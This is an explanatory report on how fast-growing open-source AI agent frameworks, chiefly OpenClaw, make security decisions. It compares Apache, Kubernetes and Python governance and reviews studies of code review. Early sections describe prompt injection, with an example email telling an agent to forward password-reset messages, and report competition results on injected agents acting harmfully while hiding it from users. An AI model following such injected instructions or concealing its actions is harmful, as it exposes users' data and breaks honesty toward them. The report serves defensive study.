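# Governing security-critical decisions in fast-growing open-source AI agent frameworks

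## What are AI agent frameworks, and which decisions about them affect security?

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files, accounts and messages, so that the model can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a chatbot can draft an email cancelling a hotel booking, but an agent can also find the booking in the user's inbox, send the email and note the refund in a spreadsheet, because the framework holds the passwords and runs the commands.

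Open-source agent frameworks, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, are only a few years old. LangChain appeared in October 2022 and gave programmers ready-made parts for combining model calls with document search. AutoGPT followed in March 2023. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first viral program in which a model planned its own steps and carried them out. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for such programs to connect to outside tools and data. OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project of the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps. People who cannot program can install it, which partly explains how fast it spread.

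### From a message to a command

Suppose an OpenClaw user sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to go through this morning's email and save the invoices. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes how a WhatsApp adapter converts the message into a standard record of sender, text and attachments. The record then goes to the gateway, a program that runs permanently on the user's machine and through which all traffic passes. The gateway assigns the record to a session, which is one continuing conversation and its history. It handles each session's messages one at a time, because handling two at once could produce conflicting actions.

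Next the framework builds the prompt, the full text that the model will receive. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the prompt combines the project's standing instructions, descriptions of the installed skills (add-ons, often by outside authors) and background files from the user's workspace. The framework also includes the conversation so far. The model may run on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, or on the user's own hardware.

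The model outputs either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command" (a typed instruction to the operating system). The framework checks the form of the request, for instance that a number field holds a number, but not whether the command is a good idea. Then it runs the command. In the March 2026 version that Li and colleagues examined, commands ran with the full privileges of the user's account, so the agent could read, delete or send anything the user could. Users can turn on a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access, but it is off by default.

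The result of the command goes back into the prompt and the model runs again. In the invoice example, the first call might list the new messages, the next might open one, and a third might save an attachment. When the model produces an answer instead of another tool call, the loop ends and the framework sends the answer to WhatsApp. OpenClaw's default limit is 48 hours for each attempt by a model.

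### Why an agent framework differs from an ordinary library

In an agent framework, the text in the prompt largely determines what runs next, and some of that text comes from strangers. With an ordinary software library, such as one that resizes images, a programmer decides in advance which function runs on which data. Security flaws in such a library are mostly places where the code does something its author did not intend.

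Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that can read and send email has all three. An attacker need only send the user an email that tells the agent to forward password-reset messages to an outside address. The framework puts that instruction in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, a term Willison coined, and it can happen even when every component works as written. Willison adds that MCP makes it easy to create this combination by accident because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

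Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing input in a way that the database never interprets as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they only predict the next piece of text and have no internal boundary between data and instructions. He advises assuming that an attacker can steer the model and using ordinary code to limit what the model can then do.

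How often an injection works depends on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants had an easier task than real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. But successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so attackers can make up for a low rate by trying more often. At 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 tries, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

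OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends a strong model as the first and easiest layer of defence, backed by firm limits. It also warns that shutting out strangers is not enough, because any web page, email or document the agent reads can carry instructions, even if only the owner can message it. Much of an agent framework's safety therefore depends on the limits around the model, such as who may message it, which tools it has and which commands need approval. The people who run the project choose the defaults for those limits.

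### How an open-source project changes and repairs its code

OpenClaw and many comparable projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site. Anyone there can become a contributor by submitting a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A maintainer, someone with authority over the project, reviews the proposal and may merge it into the main code. Most users get the merged code when they install the next release, a numbered version of the software. OpenClaw's maintainers include Steinberger, staff of an OpenClaw Foundation and engineers from other companies, and several of them speak in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

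Security flaws have a separate reporting process. Whoever finds one sends the maintainers a vulnerability report, by convention in private, so that they can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* asks finders to report by email and to publish nothing until a fix exists. The next step is triage, which means sorting reports by validity and urgency. If the maintainers accept a report, they eventually publish a security advisory, a formal record of the flaw and the affected versions. Many flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

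OpenClaw has a control page that opens in the user's browser and connects to the gateway. In versions before 2026.1.29, the page took the gateway address from the link that opened it and connected without asking the user, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. When it connected, it sent the user's access token, a stored key that works like a password. According to OSV's advisory, *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), an attacker who got a user to click a crafted link received the token and could use it to enter the user's gateway, change its restrictions and run commands on the machine. Users who had set the gateway to accept connections only from their own computer were also exposed, because their own browser made the outgoing connection.

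The advisory gives a severity score of 8.8, which is in the "high" band. The score is based on a fixed set of questions about the attack. This attack worked over the network and needed no account or special conditions, which raised the score. It also needed the victim to click, which lowered the score slightly.

This flaw arose partly because the page did not check the address, and partly because someone chose to make it connect immediately by default. That default saves the user a click and is harmless when the link is trustworthy. The fix requires users to confirm a new address before the page connects.

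### Six kinds of security-critical decision

A security-critical decision is any project decision that can expose users to attack. There are six kinds, and only some of them involve writing code.

- Merging sensitive code: accepting a change to a sensitive path, a part of the code such as login, permissions, command execution or release scripts, where a mistake is likely to be a vulnerability. OpenClaw's gateway at one point let a connecting program declare its own administrator rights, a flaw that Li and colleagues list with a score of 9.9.
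- Classifying a report: ruling on whether the behaviour that somebody has reported is a vulnerability at all. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports that show only a prompt injection, with no bypass of a login, a policy or a sandbox.
- Setting a default: choosing what the program does until the user changes a setting. OpenClaw by default runs commands on the user's machine without asking for approval, which its maintainers describe as "intentional UX" (a deliberate choice about user experience).
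- Granting access: giving a person the right to merge code, publish versions or read private reports. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that they had treated a contributor's count of merged pull requests as a sign of trust, and that people copied other contributors' work to raise their count.
- Publishing a release: deciding that a version is ready for users. OpenClaw 2.0 changed installation, memory, plugins and security features in one update, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), so approving it meant approving all of those changes together.
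- Admitting an add-on: deciding what outsiders may offer to users through the project's marketplace. In early 2026, Li and colleagues report, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace.

The second of these depends on a project's trust model, a written statement of whom and what the project treats as trustworthy. OpenClaw's trust model assumes that each gateway has one operator or a team whose members trust one another. Under that model, a report that one team member can read another's conversations with the agent describes normal operation.

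Caution has drawbacks in all six decisions, and defaults show this most clearly. When OpenClaw's maintainers tightened the limits on the agent's workspace, users complained, and when they loosened them, they risked security incidents. Steinberger told GitHub that it is "often a hard game to find the right balance". Defaults also matter more here than in software for specialists. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, argue that non-technical users often do not recognise a risk, and that those who do may not know the remedy or be able to apply it. Users who can choose tend to choose convenience. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment in which most users had set the agent to approve actions automatically.

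### How fast OpenClaw grew

Steinberger released the program on 24 November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It drew modest attention until the end of January 2026, when it was renamed OpenClaw and spread across social media. GitHub users mark projects they like with a star, and Li and colleagues count 60,000 new stars in the four days to 2 February. On 3 March the project had 250,829 stars and passed React, a widely used tool for building web pages that had taken ten years to collect 243,438. By 26 August 2026, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks (copies that other people make to change the code) and more than 80,000 commits (recorded changes to the code), according to GitHub.

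The newest figures come from the GitHub tracking site Trendshift, whose *openclaw/openclaw* page lists 394,500 stars, 87,800 forks and 2,390 contributors. The project gained 4,855 stars in the 61 days from 16 September to 15 November 2026, fewer than in a single day at its January peak, so public enthusiasm has clearly levelled off. Work on the code has not slowed to match, with 31,660 pull requests merged over the same 61 days, or about 519 a day. Spending one minute on each would take one person more than eight and a half hours every day.

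## How do established open-source foundations decide security matters?

OpenClaw is about a year old, while the Apache Software Foundation, Kubernetes and Python have each had more than a decade to settle who decides what. Their rules differ a good deal. The easiest way to compare them is to see how each group handles a private report of a flaw, like the crafted link that gave attackers OpenClaw users' access tokens, and a proposal to change an unsafe default.

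All three handle the report under an embargo, a period in which the few people who know about a flaw keep it secret.

### Apache: project committees, vetoes and a central security team

The Apache Software Foundation is a US non-profit that houses several hundred software projects, including the Apache web server. Its members elect a nine-person board every year. The board delegates each project to a project management committee (PMC), whose chair is an officer of the foundation, according to the foundation's *ASF Glossary*. Committers can change a project's code directly. In a briefing on how it works, the foundation explains that projects must follow its policies on trademarks, releases and vulnerability handling, but that each chooses how to develop its software.

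A researcher who finds a flaw writes to the project's own security address or, if it has none, to the foundation's central security team, which forwards the report. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Project Security for Committers* sets out the default process for handling the report. Some PMC members and committers read the project's security list, which outsiders may not join. The central team automatically receives a copy of every message. The project may consult experts, including colleagues at its members' employers, if it makes clear that the matter is private.

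At the Apache Software Foundation, the project team decides whether a vulnerability report is valid and must explain any rejection to the reporter. *Reporting security issues in ASF code* defines a vulnerability as a bug that "breaks reasonable expectations of the project" and affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Some projects publish a security model, which serves the same purpose as OpenClaw's trust model. Reporters to those projects must describe which of the model's guarantees the flaw breaks. The foundation refuses raw output from code scanners because so much of it is wrong.

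Once the team accepts a report, it obtains a CVE number from the central security team, the only group that can assign one to an Apache project. The team agrees on a fix on its private list, shows the reporter the fix and a draft announcement, and tries to settle a release date. If the reporter stops answering, the work continues. A committer then adds the fix to the public code without mentioning security, and the project publishes a release before announcing the vulnerability. The announcement gives users enough information to judge their own risk but normally omits steps for reproducing the attack. The Apache Software Foundation requires an advisory for every vulnerability in released code, even a minor one.

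This secrecy is incomplete, because anyone can read the fix between the day it enters the code and the day of the release. The Apache Software Foundation advises projects to use the usual public review but disguise the fix's security purpose, for example by including it in a general clean-up. It discourages working wholly in private except in rare cases, such as when an early leak would be unusually damaging.

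Disguising a security fix protects users less than it did a few years ago. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes embargoes less effective and forces projects to patch and release faster. If he is right, the dangerous period is between the public fix and the release, and Apache's release vote normally takes up 72 hours of it.

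The Apache Software Foundation requires each release to have at least three votes in favour from members of the project management committee (PMC), and more votes for than against. Nobody can veto a release. If someone finds a serious problem, the community usually cancels the vote, but the final decision generally lies with the release manager, the volunteer who prepares that version. In an emergency on the scale of Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in Apache's Log4j logging library, the PMC can prepare the release privately and then hold a shorter public vote.

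Code changes follow a stricter rule. Any committer can veto one by voting against it and giving a technical reason, such as that it opens a security hole. Nobody else can lift the veto, although the PMC decides whether a doubtful reason is valid. Committers can also veto a change that has already been made, and the project must then remove it. A committer who is outvoted on a release can therefore still veto the change that makes it dangerous.

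The veto can also work against security. A new default is a code change, so a committer with a technical objection could veto a proposal to make a program ask before it runs a command. The foundation's examples of valid reasons for a veto include harm to performance as well as a security exposure. The rule favours existing code, so it can protect an unsafe default as well as a safe one.

Apache projects also choose when review happens. Under review-then-commit, a change needs three votes in favour and no veto before it enters the code. Under commit-then-review, committers make changes at will and others may object afterwards. The foundation's glossary describes commit-then-review as useful for rapid prototyping but likely to let more bugs through. *Do We Run How We Say We Run?* (Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2017 email in which a NetBeans developer wrote that most Apache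 projects used commit-then-review for all their code. The developer suggested requiring review first only on the branch (a separate copy of the code) for the next release. Another Apache project's rules apply commit-then-review to typos and documentation and have a separate rule for code.

Full review-then-commit would be hard to apply to a project as busy as OpenClaw. The project merges 519 pull requests a day, which would require at least 1,557 approving votes under this policy.

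The Apache Software Foundation's security report for 2020 noted that the central security team, as a committee of the board, can block the releases of a project that neglects its vulnerability reports or, at worst, archive the project. The foundation counted 441 reports of new vulnerabilities across 99 projects in 2021, a little more than one a day, which is modest by the standards of 2026.

In August 2026 the Apache Software Foundation's central staff began finding flaws themselves, scanning 230 code repositories over three days with Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). They wanted the foundation to run such scans on its projects' terms, since AI-written reports were going to arrive anyway. Sensitive findings went to each project's private list with a drafted patch. The scans save maintainers time searching for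 flaws, but each project management committee (PMC) still decides what a finding means and when to fix it, according to the same post.

### Kubernetes: one response committee and written proposals

Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many computers. Google released it in 2014, and it now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation. The CNCF provides money and a legal home. Contributors elect a Steering Committee to run the project.

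In this project, researchers send reports by email or through a bug bounty programme, which pays finders for valid reports. A Security Response Committee, a small group of volunteers from several companies, handles reports for the whole project. Under the project's published rules, a committee member acknowledges and analyses each report within three working days.

The committee assesses the report and its severity, whereas Apache leaves this to the people who wrote the code. It appoints one person to lead the fix, and that person brings in engineers who know the affected code. They work in a private repository, so most maintainers don't learn about the flaw during the embargo. The committee negotiates a publication date with the reporter and makes the final decision. When the fix is straightforward, it expects to publish about seven days after the report.

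Many people get Kubernetes from companies that package their own versions, and these distributors can apply to join a private mailing list that gives them advance notice of vulnerabilities. They must have a public record of fixing security problems and keep what they learn secret. Advance notice lets their users receive the fix on the day of the public announcement, but every company on the list adds people who could leak the information. The announcement includes the CVE number, the affected versions and the available fixes or workarounds.

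A proposal to change a default follows a different process if it amounts to a new feature or significantly changes behaviour. Its author writes a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal, which describes the purpose, design, risks and testing of the change. The special interest group responsible for that part of the system must approve it. The project's template includes a question about how security will be reviewed and by whom. A separate group of reviewers checks whether the people who run Kubernetes could monitor the feature and switch it off.

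Kubernetes also ties defaults to maturity. A new feature starts in a stage called alpha, where it is off unless an administrator enables it, and reaches general use only after further stages. OpenClaw's default for running commands is nearly the reverse. Kubernetes administrators can be expected to enable what they need, but many OpenClaw users cannot, so the same rule would inconvenience an agent framework's users more.

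Ordinary patches need a reviewer and an approver but no written proposal. Files in the repository list who can fill each role for each part of the code. An approver can block a change to a sensitive path by withholding approval. This protection depends on the people listed, so a sensitive path with careless or absent owners gets weak review regardless of the rules for proposals.

### Python: an elected council and a response team

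For almost three decades, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, had the final say on the programming language. He stepped down in July 2018 after a bitter dispute over a small addition to its syntax. Python's core developers, who can merge code, then debated several governance models and voted for a five-member Steering Council.

Python's core developers set out the steering council's powers in PEP 13, one of the Python Enhancement Proposals the project uses to make large decisions. They elect the council after each yearly feature release, and no more than two members may work for the same employer. The council can accept or reject any proposal, but under PEP 13 it should seek consensus and use its powers as little as possible. The Python Software Foundation holds the assets, raises money and employs a few people, including a developer who works on security, but leaves the direction of the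 language to the council.

Researchers report security flaws in Python to the Python Security Response Team, which works under embargo with the reporter and any core developers it needs. For a long time, custom determined who belonged to the team and how they joined. PEP 811, written in 2025, set out how members join and leave and what they must do. Even a careful project with an elected council can evidently go for years without written rules for the people who see its most sensitive information.

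Core developers review the fix. Each version of Python has a release manager, who can keep a change out of that version and personally merges changes into older versions that receive only security fixes. The council is the last resort in a dispute. Afterwards the response team sends an advisory to a public mailing list, and the foundation publishes the CVE record.

The Python project has already decided a case much like the unsafe default. Until late 2014, Python's standard tools for fetching web pages over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, did not check whether a server's certificate was genuine, so an attacker on the same network could impersonate any website to a Python program. PEP 476 proposed turning the check on by default, and the project did so in versions 2.7.9 and 3.4.3. Some programs stopped working, particularly inside companies that issued their own certificates. A later proposal,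 PEP 493, gave administrators of Python 2.7 ways to delay the change.

Python's developers faced a complaint that users of agent frameworks would recognise: a safer setting had broken people's work. They responded with a public document that explained the danger, identified who would be inconvenienced and told them how to opt out. This process takes weeks or months of discussion, which is tolerable for changing a default but too slow for fixing a reported flaw. Python and Kubernetes both handle reported flaws through a separate process.

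### Do written rules change what projects do?

Researchers have studied governance documents and habits in some detail, but none of the five studies below counted vulnerabilities, timed security fixes or checked whether dangerous code got through. They provide only indirect evidence about security, because they examine whether projects follow rules and whether shared authority speeds up work.

Chakraborti and colleagues examined 208 projects in the Apache Incubator, which prepares new projects to become full members of the foundation. They split the Incubator's policies into 422 rules and used language models to compare them with 723,863 emails from public developer lists. About a quarter of the rules (106) hardly came up in the emails. Across 42 topics, those with more rules did not reliably generate more routine activity (correlation of 0.23).

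The number of rules did correlate (0.744) with how closely the emails resembled the policy's wording. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that projects absorb detailed policies. Part of the correlation may come from the scoring, which compared each activity with the closest rule on its topic, so topics with more rules had more chances of a close match.

Neither activity nor closeness to policy on the five most regulated topics predicted which projects would graduate from the Apache Incubator, but projects that spent more effort on organising patches graduated more often. The researchers caution that these are correlations. They could also learn little from their data about embargoed flaws, since Apache requires projects to handle those on private lists.

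Most open-source projects have no governance document. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) searched 8,000 popular GitHub repositories for files with "governance" in the name and found usable ones in 54, fewer than 1%. An agent framework without such a file is therefore typical of open-source projects.

The researchers extracted 133 roles from the 54 files and compared their powers and duties. The same title meant different things in different projects. "Maintainer" was the broadest, and could cover merging code, sorting bug reports, publishing releases, mentoring newcomers and representing the project in public. Only two roles were mainly for reviewing and three for triage. The researchers call this the maintainer paradox, because documents meant to distribute authority concentrate it in the same few people. Security disclosure appears in the study only as an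 example within a category that also covers merging and releases, so the researchers did not count how many projects specify who handles a vulnerability. Many projects keep that information in a separate security file, which the search would have missed.

*Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares the earliest and latest versions of governance files in 637 repositories, with data ending in 2022. The average number of kinds of role rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the average number of kinds of action rose from 3.86 to 4.46. Adjusting for the greater length of later files removed roughly half or more of each increase. Mentions of oversight bodies grew from 1.55% to 2.70% of all mentions of roles, while the share for project leaders did not change reliably.

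These changes are small, and the data can't fully support the paper's title. Only 279 of the 637 files had versions from different days, so the median gap between the two versions was zero days. A project with a governance file may also still be under its founder's control. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that they studied text rather than behaviour and that important rules are often elsewhere, such as in the files that list who must approve changes to each part of the code. Their results do suggest that projects add roles to their first document more often than they rewrite it, so a founder's early version is likely to last.

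The study closest to OpenClaw's problem is *Governance Matters* (Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues, 2026), which compares roughly a year before and after a reform of data.table, a widely used add-on for the statistical language R. By 2023, the project's one core maintainer could not keep up with the proposed changes. In December 2023, the project adopted written rules that separated reviewers from committers and made a named person responsible for releases.

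The average time to close a pull request, grouped by the month in which it was opened, fell from a peak of about 860 days to as little as 4. This drop overstates the reform's effect, because the average was already falling by 57 days a month before December 2023 and many of the older requests closed only once the new rules were in place. The average also leaves out requests that were still open, so recent ones that were stuck would not raise it. The backlog is better evidence. It had been growing by about 2.5 pull requests a month and shrank by about one a month after the reform, a statistically significant change in trend. More people also reviewed code.

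Even so, the written rules may not be the only cause of the improvement. A grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for outreach in the same period, and volunteers were translating the software and mentoring newcomers. Two of the researchers belong to the data.table project, and only 17 contributors gave usable answers to the survey. The reform probably helped a stalled project use more reviewers, but nobody checked whether the faster reviews caught as many mistakes. OpenClaw, which merges hundreds of changes a day, does not have data.table's kind of delay.

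Borrowing another foundation's whole system is also risky. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (Ashok, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used records of who worked and talked with whom to train models to predict which young projects would survive in the Apache, Eclipse and OSGeo foundations. The models predicted well within the foundation that supplied their training data and much less well in the others. The signs of a healthy project at Apache are therefore only a partial guide elsewhere, though the study had only 20 OSGeo projects to test.

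### What EU law will require of open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, will soon require some of these bodies to have a written security policy. The Act places security duties on companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU, and lighter duties on open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to specific open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures that they remain viable. The definition covers only legal persons, so a foundation can qualify but a private individual cannot.

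Article 24 requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. The policy must cover how developers document, address and fix vulnerabilities, and promote sharing information about them within the open-source community. Stewards must also cooperate with the national authorities that supervise the market, and give them the documentation on a reasoned request. The article doesn't prescribe a council, a veto or a number of reviewers, so Apache, Kubernetes and Python could each comply in their own way.

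Stewards also take on part of the manufacturers' duty to report. To the extent that a steward is involved in developing a product, it must notify a national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in that product. The first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The steward must send similar notices about severe security incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as build servers, and must also inform users of those incidents. The notices to the authorities are not public, but they give government bodies embargoed information that Apache, for example, now limits to the project, its security team and people they choose to consult.

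The regulation entered into force on 10 December 2024. Under the adopted text, manufacturers' reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most other provisions, including Article 24, apply from 11 December 2027. Because stewards' reporting duties come from Article 24, on a literal reading they start on the later date. Authorities can order a steward to correct a failure to comply, but the regulation exempts stewards from its fines.

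## How well does code review catch security flaws?

Apache's vetoes, Kubernetes' approvers and Python's core developers can stop a dangerous change only if somebody notices the danger. Researchers have measured how often that happens, first among human reviewers and more recently for AI-generated code and reviews. Reviewers' success at catching security flaws depends heavily on the kind of flaw and on whether they are looking for one.

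### What a reviewer sees

A reviewer who opens a pull request on GitHub sees its title, the author's description, the results of any automatic tests and the diff, which shows the lines the author added, changed or removed. The reviewer can also open the project's other files, but has to decide which of perhaps thousands to read.

*Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?* (Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan, 2016) is a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It distinguishes ordinary bugs, which usually stop a program from doing something it should, from vulnerabilities, which let somebody abuse what the program does. A test or an annoyed user will often expose an ordinary bug, but a vulnerable program can pass every test and work perfectly for honest users. Ordinary bugs are also a poor guide to where vulnerabilities are. In Chromium, the files with the most bugs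 for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities, according to a summary of this research in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017).

Some flaws consist of something missing, such as a check on who owns a file. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from flaws that a reviewer can point to, such as an unsafe operation. No line of code shows that a check is missing, so the reviewer has to know that it belongs there, often because similar code elsewhere in the project has one.

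In one example, an automation platform added a feature that let users resume a paused run by supplying its identifier. The platform checked that the user had access to the project named in the web address, but an older function that the change did not touch fetched the run without checking that it belonged to that project. Anyone with the identifier of another project's run could therefore read its conversation and answer its request for human approval. A reviewer who read only the diff would have found nothing obviously wrong. OpenClaw's control page had a similar gap. It connected to a new address without asking the user to confirm.

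### Do more reviewers mean fewer vulnerabilities?

In one release of Chromium, vulnerable files had gone through more code reviews than other files, with more people taking part, but fewer of those people had experience with security. Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues (2014) report this in *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities*, which tested the old open-source slogan "many eyes make all bugs shallow". They counted a file as vulnerable if the project later fixed a flaw in it that had a CVE number.

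The researchers suggested "bystander apathy", in which each reviewer leaves the hard checking to the others. Another possible explanation is that important or complicated files get more reviewers and contain more flaws. A correlation within one project can't distinguish between these explanations.

Thompson and the computer scientist David Wagner compared 2,881 GitHub projects. The projects had 464,280 reported issues, too many to read, so Thompson labelled 1,097 by hand and trained a neural network on them to estimate what share of each project's issues concerned security. The estimates were off by 4% on average, which is a lot when security bugs make up only 4.5% of all issues. Random errors of this kind would probably hide a real effect more often than create a false one.

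Thompson counted a pull request as unreviewed if its author merged it and nobody commented. Ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.7% more security bugs, after adjusting for the project's size, age, popularity and several other features. Neither the number of people commenting on a typical pull request nor the number of comments on specific lines had a detectable relationship with security bugs.

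To better estimate the causal effect of code review, Thompson compared projects that began reviewing changes partway through their lives with projects that did not. Adopting review appeared to reduce security issues in projects that already had many of them, although reports of all kinds increased. Projects were not randomly assigned to adopt review, so some may have adopted it as part of a wider security effort. The automatic review services of the time were associated with fewer issues overall but had no detectable effect on security bugs.

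Some review therefore seems better than none, but there is little sign that extra reviewers add much. Thompson also used a generous measure of review, counting even a single comment from a second person.

### Which flaws reviewers miss

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, examined reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's laptop operating system, where review is mandatory. They searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 and found 516 in which a reviewer had spotted a security flaw. Working backwards from the project's bug tracker, they also found 374 in which reviewers had approved a change that contained one. The kinds of flaw that reviewers caught were very different from the kinds they missed.

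| Kind of flaw | Reviewers caught | Reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between parts running at once | 109 | 13 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a buffer | 65 | 17 |
| Exposure of a resource to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 |
| Poor checking of input | 9 | 72 |
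| Poor access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

These figures are not detection rates, because Paul and colleagues collected the caught and missed flaws in different ways, and nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. The contrast between kinds of flaw is still striking. A reviewer can recognise a dangerous function from a single line, but usually has to understand a larger part of the program to notice poor access control, and may have to run the code to notice poor input checking.

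Access control is especially important in an agent framework because it determines who can give the agent orders. OpenClaw had an access control flaw that let a connecting program declare its own administrator rights.

Paul and colleagues also built a statistical model of what distinguished the successful reviews. The best predictor was the number of directories (folders of code) a change touched, and reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw in a change that touched many. The number of reviewers made no significant difference, which agrees with Thompson's result. The odds of reviewers catching a flaw were about 4.5 times as high when the change was a bug fix.

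People who had done more reviews in the project were less likely to catch a flaw, while people who had reviewed the same file before were more likely to. Paul and colleagues suggest that heavy reviewers may be tired or hurried, or that finding security flaws is a separate skill that ordinary reviewing does not teach, but their data can't show which explanation is right. Another possibility is that the busiest reviewers get the hardest changes. The finding about familiarity with the file is more useful, and it offers some support for Kubernetes' practice of naming approvers for each part of the code.

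### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

All of these results come from records of past work. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) instead reports an experiment in which 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, reviewed a 160-line change containing two security flaws. The code wrote users' email addresses and passwords to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

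The researchers divided participants into four groups. One received no special instructions, and another was told to focus on security. The other two got the same security instruction and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had seven items tailored to this change.

Of the 33 reviewers who did not get the instruction, 1 (3%) found the log flaw and 7 (21%) found the weak password protection. Of the 41 who got only the instruction, 19 (46%) found the log flaw and 25 (61%) found the weak password protection. Neither checklist significantly improved detection further, even though the shorter one contained only questions relevant to the change.

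Several participants in the group without the instruction said they had been thinking about the code's structure or readability. Three thought that finding the weak password protection was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment. In a project without such an assessment, the flaw would go undetected.

This is the clearest evidence that a simple change in how people review can help, but the effect is probably weaker in everyday review. The participants had one short code change to examine and no backlog. A maintainer who sees the same instruction on every pull request may soon stop noticing it. Both flaws were also visible in the changed lines, unlike the missing check on the automation platform. Even so, more than half of the reviewers who had the instruction missed the log flaw.

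The studies of Chromium OS and GitHub projects give little sign that a second reviewer adds as much as independent review would, perhaps because reviewers tend to share blind spots or rely on each other. If two reviewers each had a 46% chance of finding a flaw and their chances were independent, at least one would find it about 71% of the time.

Experience does not reliably make reviewers better at finding security flaws. Thompson describes an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues in which reviewers inspected a web application with known flaws. No reviewer found all of them, and more experienced reviewers were not significantly more accurate.

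### Security changes written by coding agents

Since 2025, much of the code waiting for review has come from coding agents, programs that write a change and submit it as a pull request. Two studies from 2026 examine how maintainers handled security-related pull requests from these agents. Both draw on AIDev, a public collection that includes 33,596 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in fairly popular GitHub projects. Their samples overlap, so the studies don't independently confirm each other.

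Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related changes made by AI agents by searching for keywords and checking each result by hand. Most of the changes added security features or fixed vulnerabilities. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the 1,130 that had reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other changes. The median security change took 3.92 hours to close, against about seven minutes for the others.

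Most of the difference in merge rates comes from the length of the changes' descriptions, rather than extra caution about security. Siddiq and colleagues sorted the changes into three groups by description length. In the short and medium groups, maintainers merged security changes about as often as others (around 86% against 84%). In the long group, they merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. Three quarters of the security changes were in the long group, which lowered their overall merge rate.

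Security changes written by people did better than those written by agents. In the same projects, maintainers merged 79.2% of people's 634 security changes, and the median change took seven hours to close. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the gap between people and agents as a sign that reviewers distrust agents more when security is involved. However, they did not adjust this comparison for the size of the changes, so the gap may largely reflect the length of the agents' changes.

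Agents' changes to security configuration, such as access rules, closed fastest, in a median of 52 minutes compared with almost ten hours for new security features. Maintainers merged 70% of these configuration changes. Some took far longer to close, and a short change may deserve a short review, but a project's defaults are often such settings, and in an agent framework one changed line can remove a limit for every user.

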